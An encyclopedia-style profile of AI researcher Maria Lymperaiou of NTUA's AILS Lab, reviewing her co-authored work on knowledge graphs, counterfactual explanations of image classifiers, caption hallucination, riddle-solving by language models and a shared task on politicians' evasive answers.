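# Maria Lymperaiou: career and research on knowledge, reasoning and unlearning in AI

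## Who is Maria Lymperaiou, and what does her published record show?

Maria Lymperaiou is an artificial intelligence researcher in the Artificial Intelligence and Learning Systems Laboratory (AILS Lab) at the National Technical University of Athens (NTUA). She studies language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text, and vision-language models, which process images and text together. Since 2022 she has published on supplying these models with outside knowledge, explaining their decisions, testing how they reason and making them forget text they have memorised. She wrote nearly all of these papers with the lab's director, Giorgos Stamou, and its students.

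### Studies and posts

Few sources cover her career. Her AILS Lab staff page, *Maria Lymperaiou*, listed her as a PhD candidate in September 2025. An undated profile on AIhub, a site about AI research, is also titled *Maria Lymperaiou* and describes her as a PhD student in NTUA's School of Electrical and Computer Engineering. Her listed interests there include natural language processing (using computers to handle human language) and multimodal learning, which combines different kinds of data, such as images and text. A March 2026 paper lists her with an NTUA affiliation and a lab e-mail address, but no job title.

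Her first degree, the start of her doctorate and the subject of her thesis are undocumented, as is whether she has since finished the doctorate or taken another post. Stamou is not identified as her supervisor in any source. His name is on almost all her papers, but lab directors often co-sign their members' work. Neither profile includes a statement by her on AI risk, alignment or governance, and her technical papers are not evidence of her views on these subjects.

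She is a contact for at least nine of the projects in AILS Lab's *Diploma thesis topics* (2025), a list of projects offered to students for 2025–26. Athanasios Voulodimos is the official supervisor of all nine, in some cases jointly with Stamou. They include visual puzzles, "what if" questions about videos, and a test of whether an irrelevant reference price shifts the bids of language models competing in auctions. She has published on unlearning, but a project on that subject has other contacts. The auction project is close in subject to some of the applied work she has co-authored, on contract analysis (PAKTON) and on trading agents built on language models (StockSim and ATLAS).

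AILS Lab was formed by merging two older NTUA groups, the Image, Video and Multimedia Laboratory and the Intelligent Systems Laboratory, whose work on neural networks, multimedia analysis and fuzzy logic goes back to 1989. It has 40 members, including four faculty and 22 researchers and PhD students. The older groups also worked on knowledge representation, which means writing down facts in a form that a computer can reason with. This work is relevant to Lymperaiou's research, much of which relies on knowledge graphs, databases of concepts joined by named relations, such as "dog is an animal".

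### From first author to co-author

Publication records are a better guide to her career than the profiles. Her page on dblp, a large computer science bibliography, had 23 entries on 20 August 2024. Seven of these are the published versions of papers also listed as preprints (drafts that researchers post online), so the page covers 16 separate works. Stamou co-wrote all 16. Giorgos Filandrianos, another member of the lab, co-wrote eight, and Konstantinos Thomas co-wrote three.

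Computer scientists usually list the person who did most of the work as first author. Lymperaiou was first author of both of her works from 2022, three of seven from 2023, and none of the seven from the first eight months of 2024. The ACL Anthology's *Maria Lymperaiou*, part of an archive of computational linguistics research, lists twelve of her papers from 2024 and the first seven months of 2025, and she is first author of none. Voulodimos began co-writing papers with her in this period, including four of the five from 2025. The main exception to the trend is her 2022 survey of knowledge-enhanced multimodal learning, written with Stamou, which the journal *Artificial Intelligence Review* published in October 2024, according to CSAuthors' *Maria Lymperaiou*.

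Theodoti Stoikou's research is a good example of the student-led work. In July 2023 Stoikou completed an NTUA diploma thesis, *Linguistic counterfactuals for visual question answering*, about models that answer questions on images. Stoikou used structured knowledge to replace single words in the questions, then compared the models' answers before and after. The method is related to the counterfactual explanations that recur in Lymperaiou's papers. The university's catalogue lists Stamou as the advisor and Stefanos Kollias and Voulodimos as committee members, but does not mention Lymperaiou. She had still taken part in the research. Four months earlier, Stoikou, Lymperaiou and Stamou, in that order, had posted a joint paper on the same subject, *Knowledge-Based Counterfactual Queries for Visual Question Answering*, which they presented at a 2023 symposium of the Association for the Advancement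 of Artificial Intelligence. How the three divided the work is unknown, as it is for most of the later papers, so credit for their results belongs to the teams.

Lymperaiou publishes at mainstream venues in her field. She has published more than once at each of COLING and EMNLP, two of the main conferences on computational linguistics. Her other papers appeared at NeurIPS, a general machine-learning conference, and in the *Findings* volumes of ACL and EMNLP, which hold papers accepted outside the main conference programme.

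### Training, prompting and competitions

Most of these papers focus on how researchers get a language model to do a particular job. Developers first train the model on a broad body of text, which is called pre-training. Researchers then commonly use one of two methods. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of data, which changes the model itself. Prompting leaves the model unchanged and puts instructions, perhaps with a few worked examples, in the text it receives.

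The lab has worked at each of these stages. For BabyLM, a contest in pre-training models on small amounts of text, Nikitas Theodoropoulos, Lymperaiou and three colleagues tested whether machine-written stories could supplement limited training data. They trained one model on short stories, had it write new endings, and added these to the training text of a second model. They reported in the ACL Anthology that the extra stories occasionally brought modest gains but overall hurt the second model's grasp of language. The lab used prompting in a 2025 contest on answering questions about tables. Andreas Evangelatos, Lymperaiou and other colleagues prompted a model to turn each question into computer code, ran the code on the table and had errors corrected. They came first in both parts of the contest among teams using proprietary models.

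Contests of this kind are called shared tasks. Several teams solve the same problem on the same data, so their methods can be compared fairly. SemEval is a yearly series of shared tasks on the meaning of language. Lymperaiou co-wrote five papers by the lab's team, AILS-NTUA, at SemEval in 2024 and 2025. One was on the table contest, one on brain-teasers, one on unlearning, and two on detecting hallucinations, meaning fluent output that is false or unsupported by its source. A ranking shows which system did best on one dataset under one scoring rule, but it is weaker evidence of why, since competing systems tend to differ in many ways at once.

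### Politicians' evasive answers: from dataset to shared task

For SemEval-2026, the lab moved from competing to organising a task, which grew out of a dataset about politicians who avoid questions. Peter Bull, reviewing studies of televised interviews in 2003, found that politicians gave clear replies to 39–46% of questions, compared with 70–89% for other interviewees. In *I Never Said That*, Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2024) asked whether software could tell the clear replies from the rest. Lymperaiou was the third of five authors. The other two were Chrysoula Zerva, who works in Lisbon, and Stamou.

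The researchers collected 287 interviews with George W. Bush, Barack Obama, Donald Trump and Joe Biden, dating from 2006 to 2023, from the White House website. Interviewers often ask several questions at once, so the researchers had ChatGPT split each exchange into single questions, each with its part of the answer, which produced 3,445 pairs. An expert with a background in political science trained three annotators, who checked the splits against the original interviews and labelled the answers. To test whether the annotators were reading the original interviews, the researchers also planted 31 doctored extracts that pointed to a wrong label. None of the annotators was misled by them.

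The labels have two levels. At the upper level, a clear reply allows only one reading, an ambivalent reply has the form of an answer but allows several readings, and a clear non-reply openly withholds the information. The lower level divides these into nine types. A clear reply has a single type, *explicit*. The five ambivalent types are *implicit*, *general*, *partial*, *dodging* and *deflection*, and the three types of clear non-reply are *declining* to answer, *claims ignorance* and asking for *clarification*. For example, if someone asks, "Have you seen my chocolates?", the reply "The children were in your room this morning" is *implicit*, while "I don't know" is *claims ignorance*.

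Thomas and colleagues had annotators judge how many readings an answer allows, not whether the speaker meant to evade, because intent is hard to judge and invites bias. A system trained on these labels can therefore flag an unclear answer, but it cannot show that a politician was unclear on purpose, even though the later competition was subtitled *Unmasking Political Question Evasions*.

To see how far people agree on the labels, all three annotators labelled the same 317 pairs. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

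κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here P is the average share of annotator pairs that agree on an answer, and Pₑ is the share expected by chance. A κ of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Annotators almost never confused clear replies with clear non-replies (κ = 0.97). They had trouble with the ambivalent replies in between, and they agreed less on the nine lower-level labels than on the three upper-level ones.

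The two-level scheme comes directly from the 2024 paper, according to *CLARITY*, the website of the resulting SemEval shared task. The organisers released training data in July 2025 and held the evaluation in January 2026. Because the original test data was already public, they prepared a new set of 237 pairs from 43 interviews, this time with only two annotators per pair for lack of time. Teams could predict the upper-level labels, the lower-level labels or both. *SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) reports that 124 teams registered, with 41 appearing on the upper-level leaderboard and 33 on the lower-level one.

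The score was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. F1 is 2pr / (p + r), where precision p is the fraction of answers given a label that should have it, and recall r is the fraction of answers that should have the label that were given it. A prediction was correct if it matched any annotator's label.

| Level | Labels | Annotator agreement, 2024 (κ) | Best baseline (macro-F1) | Best entry, 2026 (macro-F1) |
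|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity (upper) | 3 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| Evasion (lower) | 9 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

The winning score is 0.89 in the abstract of the task paper but 0.85 in another passage. The higher figure fits the range of 0.82 to 0.89 that the organisers give for the top five systems. Either score is far above the baseline, the reference score from the 2024 experiments. At the lower level, only one team matched the baseline and none beat it.

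Between 2024 and 2026, the better way to get a good score changed from fine-tuning to prompting. In the 2024 experiments, prompting ChatGPT without examples scored 0.41 at the upper level, while fine-tuning Llama-70b, a language model from Meta, scored 0.68. In the competition, all five leading systems at that level relied mainly on prompting newer models. One of them used GPT-5.2 to classify each answer and then re-examine only the classifications it had made with low or medium confidence, which cut calls to the model by about half. Some 14 teams fine-tuned smaller models instead, and their scores clustered around 0.75.

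The winning team identified the type of evasion first and then read off the parent category, so an answer marked *deflection* became *ambivalent*. Four of the top seven systems did this. The 2024 paper had already reported a gain from the same two-step approach, and other teams' results now show it too. Thomas and colleagues infer that fine distinctions are inherently easier for a model to reason about than coarse ones. The competition can't establish this, because the systems also differed in their models and prompts. At least part of the gain has a simpler explanation. A system that mistakes a *general* answer for an *implicit* one loses a point at the lower level but not at the upper level, because both labels lead to *ambivalent*.

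The stalled score on the nine lower labels is harder to interpret. The 237 answers average only 26 per label, so a few odd cases under a rare label can move the whole score. People also struggle with these distinctions, and the annotators' agreement on *general* versus *implicit* was just 0.43. Some of the systems' errors may therefore reflect reasonable disagreement about the labels, although counting any annotator's label as correct already accounts for part of it.

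## How does she use structured knowledge to interpret images and explain models?

Some of Lymperaiou's earliest research examined what vision-language models fail to learn from their training data. In *A Survey on Knowledge-Enhanced Multimodal Learning*, Lymperaiou and Stamou (2022) reviewed models trained on large collections of captioned images. They found that these models had a limited grasp of common sense, facts, events in time and abstract ideas, and proposed adding the missing knowledge from outside sources.

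The two authors' AIhub summary of the survey, *A survey on knowledge-enhanced multimodal learning* (2023), compares three sources of knowledge. Knowledge graphs are transparent because a reader can look up every concept and relation, but people have to build and maintain them. Language models hold far more information, but their reasoning is opaque and training them takes huge amounts of computing power. Text from the web is cheap and plentiful but less reliable.

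Developers can add this knowledge at two points. In early fusion, the model combines it with the image and text before making a prediction. In late fusion, the model predicts from the image and text alone, and the added knowledge then refines or corrects the result. If the source is a knowledge graph, it is usually encoded first by a graph neural network, which updates its description of each item using the items linked to it.

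Lymperaiou and Stamou expected knowledge graphs to make models fairer and easier to explain, because a person can trace the facts behind an answer. In the AIhub summary they go further and write that this transparency eliminates the possibility of reproducing biases and errors. That claim is too strong, because the people who build knowledge graphs can write their own mistakes and prejudices into them. Tracing the facts helps someone find such errors but does not prevent them.

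Newer models have made much of the survey's description of the field out of date. Its March 2024 revision still states that only models built for a single task can generate text or images. A year later, Lymperaiou's own team was using Claude, a family of general-purpose models from Anthropic, to caption and classify images. The AIhub summary gives the fact that water freezes in very cold weather as an example of everyday knowledge a model might lack, but current language models can supply this fact without a knowledge graph. The survey did anticipate that researchers would bring the abilities of GPT-3 and ChatGPT into vision-language models. Its concern about opaque reasoning is less dated, and much of Lymperaiou's later work is about explaining what models do.

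### Choosing an image for an ambiguous word

Her next project took its knowledge from a language model instead of a graph. The task was visual word sense disambiguation, which means choosing the image that fits an ambiguous word in context. *OPI at SemEval 2023 Task 1* (Dadas, 2023) gives the example *andromeda tree*, where "tree" shows that the picture should be of a plant and not, say, a galaxy.

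A common approach to matching a phrase with an image uses a model such as CLIP, which turns the phrase and each candidate image into vectors (lists of numbers) and picks the image whose vector is closest to the phrase's. A two-word phrase gives the model little context. In *Large Language Models and Multimodal Retrieval for Visual Word Sense Disambiguation*, Kritharoula, Lymperaiou and Stamou (2023) used language models to add context to the phrase before matching. They also tried comparing text with text and images with images, and turned the task into questions that a language model answered after writing out its reasoning. They then trained a ranking model to combine these methods, and report that its results were competitive.

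Another team took a similar approach in *Vision Meets Definitions* (2023), which used definitions written by GPT-3 and reports a significant gain over matching without them. But in *Visual Word Sense Disambiguation with CLIP through Dual-Channel Text Prompting* (2026), Bhattacharya, Perkins and colleagues tried adding definitions from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. They found that noisy additions of this kind tended to blur the meaning, and that precise prompts worked better.

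*Bridging Lexical Ambiguity and Vision* (2026), a review, reports that systems combining several models with a language model now put the right image first 92% of the time on the task. Their mean reciprocal rank is 95.77 out of 100. This measure averages the points for each answer, which are 1 if the right image comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on.

### How a counterfactual explanation works

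Lymperaiou's work on explanation goes back to knowledge graphs. Suppose a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, labels a street photo "stop". A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to the photo that would make the label "move". If "smallest" refers to pixels, the answer may be a faint speckle that no one can see or learn from. Dervakos, Thomas and colleagues (2023), in *Choose Your Data Wisely*, therefore measure the size of a change by its meaning. Lymperaiou was not an author of that paper, but her team's methods build on it. They work as follows:

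1. List the concepts in the photo, such as *car* and *person*, and do the same for photos that the classifier labels "move".
2. Price each possible edit using WordNet, which arranges concepts in a hierarchy under the general concept *entity*. Replacing one concept with another costs the length of the shortest path between them. Deleting or inserting a concept costs its distance from the top.
3. Find the cheapest set of edits that turns the first photo's list into each of the others.
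4. Choose the "move" photo with the lowest total. The edits that lead to it are the explanation.

If S is the list for the first photo and T the list for the second, the cost is:

C(S, T) = min [ Σ c(s → t) + Σ c(delete s) + Σ c(insert t) ]

The first sum covers concepts in S that the method replaces with concepts in T, the second covers the remaining concepts in S, and the third covers the remaining concepts in T. The minimum is over all ways of pairing concepts in S with concepts in T. The Hungarian algorithm finds it without trying every pairing.

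In an example with invented costs, the "stop" photo contains a car and a person, and the "move" photo contains a truck. Replacing *car* with *truck* costs 2, and replacing *person* with *truck* costs 9. Deleting *car* costs 7, deleting *person* 5, and inserting *truck* 7.

| Edits | Cost |
|---|---|
| Replace *car* with *truck*, delete *person* | 2 + 5 = 7 |
| Replace *person* with *truck*, delete *car* | 9 + 7 = 16 |
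| Delete both, insert *truck* | 7 + 5 + 7 = 19 |

The method chooses the first row. It needs only the classifier's labels, not access to its internal workings, so it can also explain proprietary models.

### Adding relations between objects

Dimitriou, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2024), in *Structure Your Data*, point out that a plain list of concepts leaves out how many objects an image contains and how they relate, so it can't distinguish a photo of one cyclist from a photo of dozens, or show whether a rider is wearing the helmet in the picture. They replaced the list with a scene graph, in which objects are points and relations such as *wearing* are links between them. The graph edit distance between two scene graphs is the smallest total weight of the edits to points and links needed to turn one into the other.

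The time needed to compute this distance exactly can grow exponentially with the size of the graphs. Dimitriou and colleagues used a faster approximation on about half of the possible pairs, then trained a graph neural network to turn each graph into a vector so that similar graphs are close together. To explain an image, the system finds the nearest vector from another class and computes the edit distance only for that pair.

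On photos of birds, this graph-based approach needed 10.5 edits on average, compared with 11.7 for Dervakos and colleagues' method and 13.1 for a method that swaps image regions and requires access to the classifier. Student volunteers with engineering backgrounds preferred the graph-based explanations in 48% of comparisons with the region-swapping method, and preferred the other method's in 26%. In comparisons with Dervakos and colleagues' method, the figures were 49% and 19%. The paper says the volunteers preferred the graph-based explanations in most cases, but they did so in just under half of each set of comparisons, because many ended in a tie.

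A second test with people is more informative because it measured what they learned. Volunteers studied the explanations and then sorted new bird photos into the classifier's categories. They got 94% right, and those who had studied only the graphs and edits, without photos, got 89%. The rival method's reported score is 82%, but it comes from a separate study.

Graphs helped less with photos of everyday scenes. For 500 photos chosen for their many relations, graphs averaged 12.1 edits, compared with 12.2 for Dervakos and colleagues' method. For 500 random photos, graphs averaged slightly more than that method. Training the network took only 13–29% less time than computing every distance, but each search after that took well under a second.

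Dimitriou and colleagues also applied the approach to a classifier that predicts COVID-19 from the sound of a cough, and found the same gender bias that Dervakos and colleagues had reported. In *Optimal and efficient text counterfactuals using Graph Neural Networks*, Lymperopoulos, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2024) adapted the idea to text, using a graph neural network to choose edits that change the topic or sentiment a classifier assigns. They report that the edits were small and fluent, and that the method was much faster than other leading editors.

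### Do classifiers and people rely on the same things?

The image methods described so far produce a list of edits between two existing photos. They assume that the classifier uses the same concepts as people. In *V-CECE*, Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by making the edits in the image and checking when the classifier's label changed.

V-CECE first finds the smallest edits, then applies them one at a time. Software locates the area to change, and the image generator Stable Diffusion repaints it. The classifier then labels the new image, and the process stops when the label changes or the edits run out. The researchers compared three ways of ordering the edits. In the first, a vision-language model picks each edit after looking at the current image. The second starts with the edits that mattered most across the whole dataset. The third uses only the edits proposed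 for that image, in the dataset-wide order. The researchers did not train any of the components for the task.

They tested V-CECE on driving photos labelled "stop" or "move". Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed its label in 97–98% of cases, after an average of 2.4–3.1 edits. DenseNet, a convolutional network (an older type of classifier), did so in 85–89% of cases, after an average of 4.8–5.4 edits. In one photo, a car blocks the road. People and Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched to "move" once the system had removed the car. DenseNet switched only after six edits, which also removed a pavement and a building.

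Spanos and colleagues then showed volunteers the edited images in order and asked when the label should change. The volunteers also judged whether the final image looked right.

| Classifier | Edits until the classifier switched | Edits until people switched | Final images that looked right |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 5.22 | 2.21 | 60% |
| ConvNext | 7.35 | 2.27 | 34% |
| EfficientNet | 5.96 | 2.66 | 30% |
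| Swin | 6.31 | 2.25 | 57% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2.91 | 1.88 | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.19 | 1.33 | 81% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.50 | 1.37 | 80% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning first | 4.33 | 2.69 | 70% |

(One passage of the paper describes the 60% for DenseNet as the share of images that looked *wrong*, which contradicts the paper's own results table.)

Spanos and colleagues conclude that the Claude models understand scenes in a way compatible with people, and that the other classifiers do not. Their results on a second dataset, of everyday scenes, make this less clear. ResNet18, another convolutional network, changed its classification in 96–98% of cases, after about 2.5 edits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed slightly more edits, with a similar success rate. The type of network alone therefore can't explain the gap on driving photos.

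The researchers also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet in producing the images, to choose where new objects should go and what to paint in place of removed ones. This may have favoured Claude as a classifier. They call the human survey modest in size and its results early insights.

The paper also states that applying all the edits is guaranteed to change the class. This is true for the lists of concepts, because the full set of edits produces the list of a real photo with the other label, but repainting the image did not change DenseNet's prediction in 11–15% of cases.

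V-CECE is still useful for finding biases. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, wrongly associated roadside vegetation with "stop". The system is slow because it has to repaint and reclassify the image after each edit. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a competing method and criticises approaches that need several passes as impractical for fast, automated use.

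V-CECE again used plain lists of concepts, without relations. *U-CECE* (Dimitriou, Chaidos and colleagues, 2026), with Lymperaiou as third author, offers a choice of three levels of detail. Single concepts are quick to compare and suit broad explanations. Sets of concepts capture simple interactions, while full scene graphs keep the whole structure but are slow to compare. The choice can depend on the available data and computing power.

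### Finding errors in image captions

The same edits can measure how far a caption departs from its image. *HalCECE* (Lymperaiou, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2025) compares the objects in a machine-written caption with those that people have marked in the image, and counts three kinds of hallucination. The caption may mention an object that is not there, such as a soda; name the wrong object, such as a chair instead of a sofa; or be too specific, such as "girl" where the annotation is "woman". The hallucination rate is the share of objects in the caption that are hallucinated. Missing objects do not count, because captions leave things out on purpose.

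The researchers tested captioning models on about 2,170 images. The rate ranged from 25% for GiT-large, a small model built for captioning, to 64% for Claude 3 Haiku when it wrote long captions. The models did worse on relations, such as a dog being *on* a lap. Between 51% and 95% of the relations in the captions did not match the annotations.

These rates probably overstate the errors. The method counts a correct object as a hallucination if the annotators left it out, and long captions create more chances for this. Claude 3 Haiku's long captions named about seven objects each, and GiT-large's fewer than two. Length doesn't fully explain Claude's rates, though, because they were still 47–54% for its short captions. Lymperaiou and colleagues suggest that Claude did worse partly because it wasn't trained on captions like those in the dataset. The method also counts "poodle" as an error when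 the annotation is "dog", even if the dog is a poodle, but over-specific words made up only 2–5% of objects.

The evidence is firmer that fluency is a poor guide to accuracy. Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model, and fluent text usually has low perplexity. Claude 3 Haiku's long captions had the lowest perplexity (42) and the highest hallucination rate for objects, while GiT-large had the lowest hallucination rate but a perplexity of 1,475. Across all models, standard language scores had almost no correlation with hallucination.

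In *Fighting Hallucinations with Counterfactuals*, Dastmalchi, An and colleagues (2026) report that large vision-language models still hallucinate frequently. They use altered images to reduce these hallucinations.

### How much depends on the chosen concepts?

All of these explanations depend on which concepts someone lists and how much weight each edit is given. Suppose the annotators of a driving dataset mark traffic lights but not their colours. A classifier might switch from "stop" to "move" only because a light is green, but no edit could express that. The explanation would instead give some other difference between the two photos.

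The lab's researchers have several answers to this. Dimitriou and colleagues advise users to choose annotations carefully and involve experts in the subject, which is sensible, but users must still solve the problem themselves. Menis Mastromichalakis, Liartis and Stamou argue in *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* that explanations should suit the user's purpose, which would mean there is no single correct list of concepts. They reason that someone deciding what to do needs a different explanation from someone testing a model.

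Dimitriou and colleagues also tried replacing human annotators with software. They used two automatic methods to describe photos of pedestrians and drivers, and both led to similar edits, such as adding a helmet to a head. This is some evidence that the results don't depend on one way of annotating, although the software's mistakes also produced vague edits. The researchers had sorted these photos by hand, so the test doesn't show how a neural network classifies them.

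The team takes its edit costs from WordNet, so the same edit always has the same cost. Users can also rule out an impossible edit by giving it an infinite cost. But consistent costs aren't necessarily the right ones, because WordNet reflects the meanings of words, not what a classifier responds to. Some of the evaluation has the same weakness, because Dimitriou and colleagues judge explanations partly by graph edit distance, which uses the WordNet costs that their method is designed to keep low. Their tests with people avoid this circularity. Repeating the experiments with a different knowledge graph would show how much the results depend on WordNet's costs.

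V-CECE is the most direct check because it tests whether changing a concept in the image changes the label. When DenseNet still labels the image "stop" after the car is removed, the classifier must be responding to something else, but the test doesn't identify what.

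## What do her experiments show about how language models reason?

A language model can answer a question correctly because it worked out the answer, or because its training data contained the question or a very similar one. The answer looks the same in both cases, so Lymperaiou and her colleagues change a familiar problem and check whether the model still gets it right. They choose the change themselves and already know the right answer to the new version, unlike in their work on counterfactual explanations.

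### Puzzles with and without rules

In *Puzzle Solving using Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024), Giadikiaroglou, Lymperaiou and colleagues divide puzzles by what the solver needs to know. Rule-based puzzles specify the legal moves or the goal. In chess and Sudoku a move always has the same result, while poker and Minesweeper involve chance or hidden information. Rule-less puzzles depend on general knowledge and include programming puzzles, riddles ("What gets wetter the more it dries?", where the answer is a towel) and stories with a missing detail, such as one about a man who stands in the rain without a hat but gets no hair wet.

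In one experiment covered by the survey, GPT-4 translated rule-based logic puzzles into a formal language and a separate program solved them, with 92% accuracy. When GPT-4 answered directly, it scored 21%, or 7% with examples in the prompt. It could evidently read the puzzles but had trouble solving them. The survey found no studies that had tried this method on rule-less puzzles.

It concluded overall that models were well behind people on riddles and commonsense puzzles and generally poor at crosswords. That conclusion is now out of date. *Logic-of-Thought* (2025) reports near-perfect accuracy on a range of puzzles using a language model and a logic program together, and in *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) Claude Opus 4.6 solved 99% of a set of riddles. However, high scores don't show whether a model reasoned out the answers or recalled them, because well-known riddles are probably in the training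 data.

### Brain-teasers in three versions

BrainTeaser is a collection of puzzles that require the solver to drop an obvious assumption. Each puzzle comes in three versions to check for memorisation. The original might be "What kind of nut has no shell?" (a doughnut). The second version rewords it, and the third keeps the reasoning but changes the subject, as in "Which type of bell doesn't make a sound?" (a bluebell). A model that has only memorised the first puzzle should fail the third.

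The lab entered a SemEval contest on this dataset. Panagiotopoulos, Filandrianos and colleagues (2024), in *AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2024 Task 9*, fine-tuned several models on about 500 multiple-choice sentence puzzles and 400 word puzzles, which depend on spelling or wordplay. Mistral-7B, a fairly small language model, did best on both types.

| Solver | Sentence puzzles | All three versions right | Word puzzles | All three versions right |
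|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92.0% | 88.9% | 91.7% | 90.0% |
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 81.7% | 70.0–72.5% | 85.4% | 71.9% |
| ChatGPT | 62.7% | 39.7% | 53.5% | 29.2% |

The abstract gives the lead over ChatGPT on sentence puzzles as more than 20%, but the gap is 19 percentage points. The result was good but not the best in the contest. Kelious and Okirim report first place on sentence puzzles, with a score of 0.98, in *Abdelhak at SemEval-2024 Task 9*.

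The scores for each version of the puzzles are more informative than the totals. On word puzzles, a DeBERTa model, which is an older and smaller type, got 81% of the originals right but only 41% of those with a new subject. Mistral-7B fell from 88% to 78%, and people scored 92% on both. Since people found the new puzzles no harder, DeBERTa's success must have depended heavily on the original wording or subject. Mistral-7B's drop is weaker evidence because it amounts to only three of the 32 puzzles in each version.

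A right answer can also come with bad reasoning. One question asked how a dog tied to a six-metre rope could reach a bone seven metres away. A fine-tuned model correctly chose the option that the other end of the rope was not tied to anything, but then explained that the dog could not reach the bone unless someone untied the rope.

The multiple-choice format also helped the models. When the researchers had DeBERTa judge each option separately, its score fell from 77% to 64% on sentence puzzles and from 67% to 29% on word puzzles. In their example, "What is the capital in France?", the answer "F" looks wrong until you see that the other options are also letters. Some of the models' success therefore came from comparing the options, which is easier than solving a riddle without them.

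### Teaching by rewriting the riddle

The same researchers then tried using rewritten riddles to help models. Researchers who put solved examples in a prompt usually choose those closest in meaning to the new question. In *RISCORE*, Panagiotopoulos, Filandrianos and colleagues (2024) argue that such examples can mislead. For instance, "A man shaves everyday, yet keeps his beard long" describes a barber. "What has a beard but never needs to shave?" sounds similar, but it uses a different trick and the answer is a tree. A better match is "Tom attends class every day but doesn't do any homework", because Tom is the teacher and, like the barber, is there to work.

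RISCORE produces such matches automatically:

1. A language model receives a riddle with its answer, identifies the reasoning that connects them, and writes a new riddle with the same reasoning and a different subject. A set of rules filters out unsuitable results.
2. The model writes the wrong options. If the options are sentences, it adapts the original wrong ones to the new subject. If they are single words, it answers only part of the riddle, and from a different category. For the tree riddle, it might have to name a person who has a beard.
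3. The options go in random order, and the new riddle joins the original in the prompt.

A prompt with four examples therefore contains two original riddles and two rewrites. The researchers compared this with prompts containing four similar riddles from the dataset, and repeated the comparison with eight examples. They tested Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Qwen2-7B and two sizes of Llama 3, with 8 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

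They began with the rewrites that people had written for BrainTeaser. As examples, these worked better than the same number of similar riddles in nine of ten comparisons, although the paper says they did so in all ten. With four examples, the gains ranged from 1 to 11 percentage points. The larger Llama model, for instance, scored 83.3% with four rewrites and 79.2% with four similar riddles. But it scored 82.5% with two similar riddles, so the rewrites raised its best score by less than one point.

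The rewrites were also less useful when the researchers picked the original riddles at random, and did better in only five of ten comparisons. Showing the same reasoning twice doesn't seem to help much unless the original riddle is relevant to the question.

The automatic rewrites did worse. On BrainTeaser, they won 10 of 30 comparisons with four or eight examples, tied three and lost 17. On RiddleSense, a second set of riddles, they won nine of 15 with eight examples but three of 15 with four. Panagiotopoulos and colleagues describe the improvements as consistent, which these results don't support.

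Another team in the same SemEval contest also had a model move riddles to new settings, and used the results to find similar examples (*uTeBC-NLP at SemEval-2024 Task 9*, 2024). In *The Riddle of Reflection*, P M, Saxena and colleagues (2025) cite RISCORE as the inspiration for rewriting riddles in seven Indian languages. They tested newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Llama 4 models, but used the rewrites as new questions, so their results don't show whether RISCORE's examples would help those models.

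### Riddles without a trick

A model can also fail by treating a straightforward question as a trick question. *The Riddle Riddle* compares real riddles with questions that look like riddles but have a literal answer.

| Model | Riddles answered correctly | Look-alikes answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94% | 47% |
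| GPT-5.4 | 91% | 44% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 84% | 38% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81% | 62% |

The look-alike scores are imprecise (the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is 20% to 43%), but the gap is large for most of these models. They often gave an inventive answer when none was needed.

These mistakes look more like habit than inability, since a model that can solve nearly every riddle can probably handle a plain question. Gemini 3.1 Pro did well on both kinds, so the look-alikes were understandable. A useful further test would be to warn the models that some questions contain no trick. If their scores then rose sharply, the problem would be that they had expected a trick, not that they couldn't reason.

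### What if π were 500?

RISCORE changes a riddle's subject but keeps its logic. In *Pitfalls of Scale*, Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025) kept ordinary questions but changed a fact that the answer depends on. They gave new values to 15 constants, such as π and the speed of light, and to 16 units of measurement. For example, a minute might have 100 seconds.

For each constant they tried a value close to the real one (π = 4.5), a distant one (π = 500) and an unrealistic one (π = −10). In a harder version, they gave one constant the value of another, so that π might take the value of Planck's constant, a tiny number from quantum physics. They then asked questions at three levels of difficulty. With π redefined as 500, the answers would be:

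| Question | Usual answer | Answer if π = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| What is the first digit of π? | 3 | 5 |
| What is π multiplied by 3? | 9.42 | 1,500 |
| What is the Earth's surface area? | 510 million km² | 81 billion km² |

The last answer uses the formula 4πr², where r is the Earth's radius of about 6,371 km. Replacing π with 500 gives 4 × 500 × 6,371² ≈ 81 billion km².

The researchers called a response *anchored* if the model had answered the question correctly before the redefinition but incorrectly afterwards, for example by still giving 3 as the first digit. They tested 19 models from the Llama 3, Mistral, Claude, Cohere Command and Amazon Titan families. They ran the newest Claude model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without its extended reasoning mode.

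They found anchoring in every model family. They also report that as models got larger, performance fell and "false confidence" rose, meaning larger models were more likely to give a wrong answer than to decline. Adding examples to the prompt or asking for step-by-step reasoning changed how often models anchored but did not eliminate anchoring.

The table shows the share of anchored responses for two families when models answered in their own words. "New value" is the unrealistic value, and "swap" is the harder type of swap.

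| Model | First digit, new value | Several steps, new value | First digit, swap | Simple sum, swap | Several steps, swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 13% | 20% | 27% | 20% |
| Llama 3 70B | 7% | 13% | 33% | 13% | 33% |
| Llama 3 405B | 0% | 27% | 27% | 7% | 53% |
| Mistral-7B | 33% | 27% | 33% | 13% | 27% |
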